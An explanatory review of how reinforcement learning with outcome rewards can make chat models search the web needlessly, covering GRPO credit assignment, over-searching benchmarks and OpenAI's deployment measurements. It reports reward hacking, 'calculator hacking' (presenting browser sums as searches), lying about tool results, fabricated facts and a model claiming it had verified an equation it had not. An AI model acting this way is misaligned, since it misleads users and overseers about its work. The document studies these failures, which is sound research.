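# Whether AI models repeat rewarded behaviour in unrelated contexts, with unnecessary web searches as the main case

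## How does reward teach a model to use a search tool?

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a language model that developers have trained to hold a conversation. It writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, which means a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Many chat models can also search the web. Developers train them to do this partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each round of training makes the behaviour found in high-scoring attempts more likely.

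Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that did not help earn the reward. It may also strengthen behaviour in contexts where it is unwanted. Unnecessary web searches are a convenient case for studying both problems because a search usually leaves a query in the log, which researchers can compare with the question.

### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot fetch a web page by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request to use an outside program such as a search engine, and the application using the model carries out the request. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs it, then sends the output back to the model, and the model writes either its answer or another tool call.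 This can repeat as often as the task requires.

Suppose a user asks who won a football match last night. The model writes a search call containing a query, the search engine returns some passages, and the application adds them to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes each new token. The model then continues writing with the score in its context.

A model starts a search by generating the first tokens of a tool call instead of the first tokens of a direct answer. Which it generates depends on the probabilities it assigns to those tokens, and no separate component makes the choice. Training that shifts token probabilities can therefore also change how often the model searches.

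A developer can require or forbid a tool call, but by default the model decides whether to make one. OpenAI's *Web search*, the companion guide for the search tool, describes a record of each action, which can be searching (usually with the query included), opening a page, or looking for text within a page. Each search costs the developer money. OpenAI has also offered models that search before every reply. When one of those models searches unnecessarily, the search results from a product decision and isn't evidence of what the model learned.

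### From rollout to updated policy

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer. A grader scores the rollout. The grader may be a program, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find a response.

When a model is trained to use a search tool, the grader is often a very short program. In *Search-R1*, a published recipe on which much later work builds, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave reward only when the final answer exactly matched the reference answer. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on the steps taken to reach it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses the same scheme and explains that search calls and retrieved passages earn no reward directly and can affect it only through the answer.

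The training algorithm has to turn these scores into changes in the policy. A common choice is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each question, the current policy produces a group of rollouts. The grader scores them all. The algorithm then gives each rollout an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

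advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes that rollout's tokens more probable when the same text precedes them, and a negative advantage makes them less probable. The updated policy then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Two other terms in the formula limit how much the policy changes. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference model.

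*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the group mean estimates how well the policy is likely to do on that question. In its example, three of five rollouts are right, so the mean is 0.6. The right ones get an advantage of about +0.8 and the wrong ones about −1.2. The less common result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, so a rare success on a hard question changes the policy a lot.

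GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in the rollout. In search training, developers normally leave out the passages the search engine returned, because the model did not write them. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that every step therefore gets equal credit, whatever it contributed to the outcome. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and found that it worked better than outcome reward on mathematics. But process supervision needs a grader that can judge individual steps, while outcome reward needs only a list of correct answers.

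Reinforcement learning can't reward searches if the model never makes any. Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate example responses, which are often written by earlier models. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TACO* with models that write code to crop or enlarge images, because such models rarely use code productively at first. A tendency to call tools can thus come from imitation as well as from reward.

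### Four rollouts

A small example shows what equal credit does to searching. The policy attempts one question four times, with these results:

| Rollout | Searched? | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | No | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing one by the other gives +1 or −1. (This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts when it computes the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, as some statistical software does, gives ±0.87 and changes nothing of substance.)

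The three rollouts that searched have a combined advantage of +1 and the one that did not has −1, so on balance the update favours searching. It would do so even if the model had known the answer in rollouts 1 and 2 and the search results had been useless, because the formula contains no term for whether a search helped.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove a general version of this sum. They divide rollouts by whether the search found a passage containing the answer, but the algebra holds equally well for a division by whether the model searched at all. The combined advantage of the searching rollouts is then

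n × p × (1 − p) × Δ ÷ σ

where n is the number of rollouts, p the share that searched, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ the accuracy of the searching rollouts minus the accuracy of the others. In the example Δ is 2/3 − 0, and 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 ÷ 0.5 comes to +1. Liu and colleagues caution that their result concerns totals of advantages, and that the full update also depends on how each token's probability responds. Still, the formula makes clear that outcome reward favours searching to the extent that searching and being right occur together.

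### When does the push towards searching last?

One group of four attempts is weak evidence that searching helps. If searching made no difference to accuracy, attempts without a search would be correct just as often, and the pushes toward and away from searching would cancel over many groups. A lasting push toward searching requires searches and correct answers to occur together across the training questions. They do on questions the model cannot answer from memory, which is why such questions are used for training. They could also occur together if the attempts that include a search happen to contain more careful reasoning. Training would then reinforce searching even though the reasoning produced the correct answers.

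Outcome reward puts very little pressure on the model to search less. Suppose all four rollouts answer correctly, three after a search and one from memory. Every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't change how often the model searches. The reward therefore does nothing to discourage searching on easy questions, where it is most clearly wasteful. Developers can add a penalty for each search, but a pure outcome reward doesn't include one, even though every query will cost money in the finished product.

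Liu and colleagues measured this misplaced credit in a training run of a three-billion-parameter model. Of the tokens that received a positive advantage, between 33% and 40% either belonged to searches made after the answer had already turned up or were in rollouts that never retrieved the answer. Training also discouraged useful searches, because 38% to 51% of the search tokens leading up to a first useful passage were in rollouts that went on to answer wrongly. The measure is rough, since it counts a passage as useful if it contains the answer as a string of text, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have established what each search contributed.

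*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the same defect to sparse outcome rewards, which do not distinguish pivotal rounds of searching from redundant ones. Feng and colleagues observe that redundant code also earns reward when it accompanies a correct answer. Citing earlier work, they state that image agents trained on outcome reward tend to call their tools too often.

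Outcome reward does not always increase searching. Jin and colleagues saw the number of searches rise during training, but in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trained agents for long research tasks, tool calls under pure outcome reward fell, recovered slightly and then fell again. The paper attributes the first fall to the length limit on rollouts, because an agent that searches for too long never finishes, and the second to shortcuts that outcome reward could not penalise. Liu and colleagues also found a shift towards answering from memory. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, accuracy rose during training, but the share of correct answers supported by the retrieved passages fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Whether searching rises or falls depends on which behaviour accompanies correct answers in a given training set, and that behaviour can be guessing from memory.

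### Names for faulty searching

Over-searching means calling a search tool when the search cannot improve the answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a question about who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model without tools replies that nobody knows, while a model with a search tool searches for an answer. They formally define over-searching in terms of averages, as the point where additional searches use more resources without raising the share of correct responses. They count "nobody knows" as correct when it is true. They don't judge individual cases because a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

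Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if a grader prefers answers that appear well researched, a model could hack it by running a search, ignoring the results, and answering from memory as if it had checked the answer.

A learned habit is behaviour that features of a situation trigger because it was reinforced, regardless of what it now achieves. A model that earned reward by searching for answers to obscure questions beginning with "who" might also search when a user asks who wrote *Hamlet*.

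A reward-seeking model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. It would search the web for who wrote *Hamlet* because it expects the grader to favour answers with sources, and it would stop if it came to believe the grader penalised searches.

One search can fit several of these terms. "Over-searching" describes what the model did, while "reward hacking" describes how the behaviour relates to what the designers intended. A useless search that earned no reward is over-searching but not reward hacking. "Habit" and "reward-seeking" are competing explanations of why the model searched.

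Faulty searches also differ in what the model did with the tool. A needless search looks for an answer the model already had, such as the number of days in a week. The search for the question about 2075 was also needless, because the model could have given the right reply without it. An unrelated search has a query that has nothing to do with the question, as when the user asks how long to boil an egg and the model looks up a train timetable. In a pretended search, the model uses the tool for something else and behaves as though it had searched. The known case is what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator in this way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) class it as a form of reward hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

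The distinction matters because these kinds of search probably have different causes. A model may search needlessly only because it is unsure of what it remembers. Caution cannot explain an unrelated search, such as looking up a train timetable when asked how long to boil an egg. A pretended search also misleads the user. An outcome reward is the same in all three cases as long as the final answer is right.

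Rewarding a model for searching in one context may also make it search more in contexts where searching is useless. Researchers call such an effect transfer, meaning a change in behaviour in one context caused by training in another. The advantage formula is not enough to predict whether this will happen, because it describes how training changes replies to the questions in the training set, and the same network also produces the replies to every other question. Suppose the training set contains only hard factual questions. A policy that searches when its memory is unreliable could earn exactly the same reward as one that searches whenever a question is factual. The two policies would behave differently only on the easy questions that the training set left out.

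## What have deployed chat models been seen to do?

Developers can look for such effects in people's conversations with a deployed model. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT at OpenAI and found calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do a sum and presents this as a search.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks what 18% of 2,450 is. The model sends the calculation to the browser tool, gets 441 back, and replies as if it had looked the figure up on the web. The answer is right, and using a tool may have been sensible, but the model gives a false account of where the number came from.

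### Is it reward hacking?

Williams and colleagues class calculator hacking as a new form of reward hacking. This is a claim about training, because nobody scores the model's reply while a ChatGPT user waits for it. If the claim is right, every case in ChatGPT is a behaviour that was rewarded in training and that the model repeats where it gets no reward. However, the paper doesn't identify the reward or show training rollouts in which the behaviour was rewarded, so the classification rests on OpenAI's judgement.

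The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, which ChatGPT users received in November 2025. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 models they studied. Because the behaviour arrived with a new model, it probably comes from something that changed between that model and the last one. Training is the obvious candidate, but the browser tool or the instructions ChatGPT gives the model could also have changed.

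A second OpenAI document, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), describes the behaviour differently. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about safety testing.) The card calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", classes it as deceptive, and confirms that GPT-5.1 Thinking showed it.

The paper's definition covers only what the model does, whereas the card's label adds a motive. Users expect an answer taken from web pages to link to those pages, but a sum has no page to link to, so a model might run a sum to get credit for searching without the work of citing.

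The card gives no example of a model reasoning this way where it introduces the label. OpenAI's graders can read the model's reasoning, so OpenAI may have seen the motive stated there, or the label may just be shorthand for a chart. Which is true matters because a model that calculates in order to avoid citing sources seems to be seeking reward, while the paper's definition would equally fit a learned habit of calling the browser.

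### How often does it happen?

Williams and colleagues found 11.0 cases per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 (about one in 9,100) and 35.2 for GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800). An assistant turn is one reply by the model, including any tool calls it makes.

The sample came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. It excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API. It also excluded every conversation with an attached file, such as those where someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks for calculations.

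All the models in the sample were Thinking models, which reason at length before they reply, and they may not receive a typical mix of questions. When GPT-5 came out, an automatic router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based partly on whether the conversation needed tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If the later models were routed in a similar way, the sample contains more tool use than ChatGPT as a whole.

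GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations. It read each one and decided, for each category of misbehaviour, whether the last assistant turn was an example. No human checked each label, although OpenAI had validated the graders earlier for its system cards.

A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent turn in 10,000 would produce 10 false cases per 100,000, nearly the whole of the GPT-5.2 figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which uses the same kind of automatic labels, warns that they may be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, made by having the model answer old conversations, used the same grading procedure. At 1.7 per 100,000, the forecast was far too low, but it offers some reassurance about the grader, which would have flagged more of those replies if it flagged innocent turns indiscriminately. The grader could still make mistakes that arise only with real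 browser results, which the simulation reproduced badly.

The rise between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. With one graded turn per conversation, the rates correspond to about 22 and 246 cases. Each rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of a little over 2 per 100,000, and the rates differ by 24 per 100,000.

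A change in what people were asking is harder to rule out. The GPT-5.2 sample covers seven weeks from 11 December 2025, including the Christmas holidays, while the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates in earlier deployments. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between neighbouring models, though for the largest changes the difference between models was greater. They add that OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, so the variation within a deployment doesn't come only from different users or questions.

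The rates are shares of all assistant turns, including the many in which the model had no reason to open the browser. If GPT-5.4 used the browser in one turn out of ten, for example, its rate would be about one case in 280 browser turns. Without knowing how often each model used the browser, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.4 misused it more readily than GPT-5.2 or simply used it more.

### Lying about tools

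A separate category, "Lying About Tools", covers replies that misstate or invent tool results, which would include quoting a search result the model never received. It differs from calculator hacking, in which the tool runs but the model misrepresents what it was used for. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 206.8, or about one turn in 480, for GPT-5.4.

The table gives the rates for both, along with the other forms of misleading or evasive behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked.

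| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | Calculating in the browser while behaving as though searching | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating tool output or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
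| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Claimed experiences | Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claimed background work | Telling the user that work is continuing when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 |

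*Cases per 100,000 assistant turns.*

Calculator hacking and lying about tools each rose by a factor of 3.2. No other category in the table rose by more than about a fifth, and three fell. More frequent tool use would produce this pattern, unlike a general decline in honesty. A model that uses tools more often has more chances to misbehave in both ways, even if it is no more likely to do so each time. A change in how GPT-5.4 learned to report on its tools would also fit, and the published rates can't separate the two explanations.

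The rates shouldn't be added together. Each category has its own grader, so one reply could count as both calculator hacking and lying about tools.

Confirmation hacking, the only category in the table explicitly about needless steps, fell by more than half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while calculator hacking tripled. GPT-5.4 therefore did not add every kind of pointless step more often than GPT-5.2 did.

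### What the other system cards report

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI ran automatic monitors over the model's reasoning in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations from pre-release trials. The monitors looked for deception such as lying about which tools the model had run or what those tools returned, inventing citations, and reward hacking. They flagged GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

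The figures don't show that calculator hacking fell sharply between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because they combine every kind of deception and a rare kind could have moved in either direction. They also come from a different measurement than the table above, where the GPT-5.2 rates cover at most 0.95% of replies, well short of 1.6%.

In another test described in the same card, OpenAI asked questions that required browsing and made every call to the browser return an error. An honest model would tell the user that it could not look up the answer. GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 9.4% of these cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 9.1%, so the large improvement in ordinary conversations hardly extended to this test. The searches were appropriate because the questions required them, but the deceptive responses concealed that they had failed.

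OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the next general model had higher rates of some kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.4 Thinking and lower rates of others. It doesn't discuss calculator hacking separately. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that the grader may have flagged truthful statements because personal details had been removed from the conversations. This problem affects measurements of this kind, and its effect may have been stronger for one model than for the other.

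Calculator hacking may have disappeared by GPT-5.6. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports seeing none when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, answered conversations originally held with GPT-5.5. This was a simulation run before release. A similar simulation for GPT-5.4 gave an estimate of 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI has since changed its method considerably, and its estimates for the misbehaviour categories are now off by a median factor of 1.5. Even a perfect simulation can miss rare behaviour, though. Zero cases in 100,000 turns, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 100,000. Calculator hacking therefore probably became much rarer, but confirming that it disappeared from ChatGPT would require measurements taken after release.

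Other kinds of pretence did continue. The GPT-5.6 card summarises a case from OpenAI's internal use of Sol in which the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had been given the expected result and had never obtained it from the integral. This resembles calculator hacking in that the model claimed to have carried out a procedure when it had not. But no browser was involved, and one summary does not show how common such cases are.

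### Needless and unrelated searches

None of these rates measures needless searching. If ChatGPT searched the web for the number of days in a week and answered "seven" with a link to the page it found, the search would be useless. But the reply would be honest, and it would fall into none of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Calculator hacking doesn't always involve a wasted tool call, because the calculation improves the answer if the sum is difficult. The figure of one turn in 2,800 is therefore neither an estimate of how often ChatGPT searches without need nor a lower limit.

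Unrelated searches are even less well documented. There seems to be no firm public report of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok searching for something unrelated to the conversation. Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, which found no new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that the audit should have detected any type occurring in more than about 3 turns per 100,000, provided that it never misses a type with at least ten cases in the sample. They assumed that reliability and had only one known example, calculator hacking, to check it against.

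The audit was also aimed at misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. It might well have flagged a model that searched for train timetables when asked about boiled eggs and then pretended the results were relevant. It could more easily have missed a model that made the same search, ignored the results and answered properly. The audit gives some reason to doubt that deceptive unrelated searches were common in GPT-5.4, but very little information about harmless ones.

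A user complaint could establish that a strange search happened, but little more. People post the searches that surprise them and not the thousands that don't, so complaints can't show how often strange searches happen. A query that looks unrelated may follow from something earlier in the conversation that the screenshot leaves out. The product may also have required the search, as with the models that OpenAI built to search before every reply. A user who already knows the answer may call a search needless even though the model would have got the question wrong without it.

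Developers can measure this behaviour more easily than outsiders because they have the queries and the full conversations. Outsiders usually can't see a model's complete reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a reply was deceptive. All the rates given here are OpenAI's measurements of its own models, and they can't be applied to Claude, Gemini or Grok, which other companies trained with different rewards and tools.

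Even complete logs are limited evidence of whether a search was needed, because they don't include the answer the model would have given without searching. To get that answer, someone has to ask the same question again with the search tool switched off and compare the result with the logged answer.

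## How often do models search when they do not need to?

Researchers make this comparison on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They count a search as needless if the model could answer correctly without it.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a search as needless only if the model had answered the question correctly in all ten attempts without tools, because a single correct answer might be a lucky guess. They used four small open models and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

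| Model | Searched when it knew the answer | Searched when it did not | Needless share of all its searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 32% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 43% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 26% | 64% |

*Calculated from the counts that Cheng and colleagues give. "Knew" means ten correct answers out of ten.*

By this standard, more than half of every model's searches were needless. The models knew the answers to roughly 70% of the questions, so searching on even a modest share of those produced many needless searches. They searched more often when they didn't know the answer, but still answered most of those questions without searching. For three of the four models, these missed searches outnumbered the needless ones.

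Rates also differ widely between larger models. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with tools for mathematics instead of search. On school-level problems that a model solved at least half the time without tools, GPT-5.2 made 0.10 tool calls per problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44, Gemini 3 made 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98.

### Questions that no search can answer

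Xie and colleagues' benchmark, OverSearchQA, pairs 594 questions that no web page could answer, like the one about the president in 2075, with 594 answerable ones. The two sets are similar in length and subject, so a difference in how often a model searches is more likely to come from whether the question has an answer.

| Category | Unanswerable questions | Example | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
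| Answer unknown | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Underspecified context | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which can mean admitting that nobody knows, correcting the premise or asking what the user means. Xie and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, and several Qwen and Llama models, with and without search. Each search returned three passages from Wikipedia, and a model could search up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and its judgement of whether a reply abstained matched a human annotator's in 84 of 100 sampled replies.

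Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, though one improved slightly.

The models abstained least often when a question was underspecified, in 27.7% of cases without search and 22.0% with it. Abstention fell most in percentage points on questions with a false premise, from 69.6% without search to 60.7% with it. In one case, the user asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, GPT-4o-mini pointed out that dragons are mythical. With search, it found water dragons, which are lizards, and named two kinds that might eat the rat.

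Search results seldom include a warning that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model classify the retrieved passages, and only 13% to 22% of those for unanswerable questions contained such a warning. When all the passages contained one, models abstained in at least 89% of cases, compared with at most 20% when none did. The passages may not explain the whole difference, because a question with an obvious flaw is easier to reject and also more likely to retrieve pages that discuss the flaw.

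These accuracy figures measure the harm that searching does, but not how often models search needlessly. If a model searches for the winner of the 2030 World Cup and then replies that nobody knows, it gets full marks even though the search was needless.

Xie and colleagues counted needless searches using the questions that six of the models had answered correctly. They had each model answer again using only its first few searches, and looked for the smallest number that still gave a correct answer. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, so about 41% of the searches were unnecessary. Llama-3.3-70B searched most (0.96 times per question, with 0.52 needed) and Mistral-Small-24B least (0.24, with 0.17 needed).

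When the model makes a lucky guess after fewer searches, this method counts the later searches as unnecessary, which makes the figure too high. It also leaves out every question the model got wrong, including unanswerable ones where it searched repeatedly and then made up an answer. Xie and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that covers the whole benchmark.

### Tokens Per Correctness

Their measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the average cost of getting one correct response:

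TPC = total cost of all responses ÷ number of correct responses

cost of a response = tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Correct responses include justified abstentions. The tokens read include the question and any passages that the search returned.

Suppose a model answers four questions. It can answer two correctly without searching, and searching helps with one of the other two. For each question it answers without search, the model reads 40 tokens and writes 100, which costs 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 110. For each question it answers with one search, it reads 440 tokens and writes 140, which costs 140 + 0.25 × 440 + 500 = 750.

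| Behaviour | Total cost | Correct | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 4 × 110 = 440 | 2 | 220 |
| Searches only where it helps | 3 × 110 + 750 = 1,080 | 3 | 360 |
| Always searches | 4 × 750 = 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

The three needless searches raise TPC from 360 to 1,000. TPC also rises from 220 to 360 when the model makes only the useful search, because the extra correct answer takes more resources than the first two did. A higher TPC with search than without therefore does not by itself show that any search was needless. In the main experiment, average TPC doubled from 382 to 765, but this increase includes the effects of both useful and needless searches.

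The weight of 500 tokens per search also looks too low. Xie and colleagues say they derived it from typical prices of $0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. TPC as published therefore gives searches much less weight relative to reading and writing than it would if it followed those prices.

TPC is more informative when accuracy stays level. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave o4-mini its built-in search tool and varied how many searches it could make. Raising the limit from zero to three increased overall accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. Raising it further to 19 left accuracy about the same, at 60.1%, but nearly doubled TPC from 4,661 to 9,120. Xie and colleagues use the term "over-searching" for extra searching that doesn't improve accuracy.

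### Reasoning models, poor sources and long conversations

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models over-search more than others, but their evidence for this is weak. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492. TPC counts the tokens a model writes while reasoning, so it would have risen even if the number of searches had stayed the same. Correct abstentions fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. o4-mini also made fewer unnecessary searches per question (0.16) than GPT-4o-mini (0.36), which doesn't reason at length before it replies.

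Deep research systems, which search repeatedly to investigate a question, have a far higher TPC. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had the highest accuracy on answerable questions of the three OpenAI systems that Xie and colleagues compared, but its TPC was about 38,900, which is 221 times the figure for GPT-4o-mini without search. The paper doesn't separate the system's needless searches from its useful ones, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the difference was waste.

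Poor sources also raised TPC. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisier collection of web pages from which they had removed Wikipedia's content, average TPC for six models rose by a factor of 3.6, which they attribute to additional searches. Those searches may have been worthwhile, since a model that gets irrelevant passages has a reason to try again. With C5, the six models answered 70.1% of the answerable questions correctly, almost as many as with Wikipedia (71.4%) and well above their average without search (about 60%).

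Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of up to nine turns, keeping the final question fixed and varying what came before it. After a series of answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, it abstained as often as before or slightly more. TPC increased with conversation length in every case, which they call a snowball effect. Some of the increase may reflect the longer text the model has to read at each turn.

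### Fixed facts and recent changes

OverSearchQA varies whether a question has an answer, while *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) varies whether the answer has changed since the model's training data ended. Its benchmark has 783 questions about fixed facts, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, and 288 about facts that had changed, such as who currently holds an office. Kale ran the latest version in August 2026 on two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. The models could decide whether to search and were allowed up to two searches per question.

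| Model | Fixed facts: correct without search | Fixed facts: correct with search | Changed facts: correct with search | Changed facts: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% |

Kale chose the fixed facts because a model could have learned them in training. But without search, GPT-5-mini got almost half of them wrong and Claude Haiku 4.5 got more than half wrong, so searching was often useful for these questions.

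Kale's counts show that the two smaller models usually searched even when they didn't need to. GPT-5-mini searched on about 97% of the questions it had got wrong without search, and on about 60% of those it had got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on about 95% and 75%, respectively. The same comparison can't be made for the larger models because the published tables contradict each other. One lists 418 questions that GPT-5 searched on and had got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% leaves only about 192 wrong answers in total.

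The smaller models' choices clearly have some connection with what they know, but it is harder to tell whether confidence drives the decision to search. Kale asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 1. Without search, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.14, so the scores were fairly reliable. With search available, the gap grew to between 0.17 and 0.27 because the models became overconfident. But they gave this second score with the answer, after any search, so it can't have caused them to search.

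The benchmark can't isolate the effect of words such as "currently" either. Kale produced the questions about changed facts by removing the date from older questions and adding such words where they fitted, so the wording and the need for a search changed together. GPT-5-mini searched on 78% of the fixed facts and 87.5% of the changed ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87% and 91%. These small increases could come from the added words or from the models identifying facts that might have changed. A cleaner test would add "currently" to a question whose answer has long been stable, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measure whether the model searched more.

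### When is a search needless?

All these rates depend on how researchers define an unnecessary search. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) summarises the strictest view, that a model should use a tool only if its own reasoning can't resolve its uncertainty. But researchers measure this in different ways.

The measured rate of unnecessary searching depends on how a paper defines it. Suppose a model makes three searches for a question that needs two. *AutoSearch* (2026) would count the whole question as over-searched, a rate of 100%, because the model could have answered before its last search. *Search Wisely* (2025) judges each search separately and would count one in three, a rate of 33%. A question-level measure in *SAAS* (2026) would give no rate, because it covers only questions that the model can answer from memory.

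A search that leaves the answer unchanged can still be a sensible check, since there is no guarantee beforehand that the model's answer is right. Even the ten-run test of Cheng and colleagues is fallible, because a model that gets a question right nine times out of ten has a 35% chance of passing it. That error rate would be tolerable for a trivia question but alarming for one about a drug dose. Xie and colleagues accept that the threshold is subjective and that medical diagnosis justifies more searching than casual conversation.

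Kale counts a search that confirms a correct answer as beneficial. By that standard, 218 of GPT-5-mini's searches on fixed facts were beneficial even though the model was right without them. Another 26 searches led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Searching is also reasonable for some questions that have no answer. A model's training data can't show whether the 2030 World Cup has taken place, because the model may be answering years after that data ends. Xie and colleagues removed a question about the death of a television character because later episodes could have supplied an answer.

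These benchmarks grade the answer and give no credit for a link, but a search that confirms what the model already knew is useful to a student who needs a reference. A developer's instructions may also ask for sources or for a search, and small changes in their wording matter. Xie and colleagues lowered TPC in all six models they tested by adding a warning that the question might be unanswerable.

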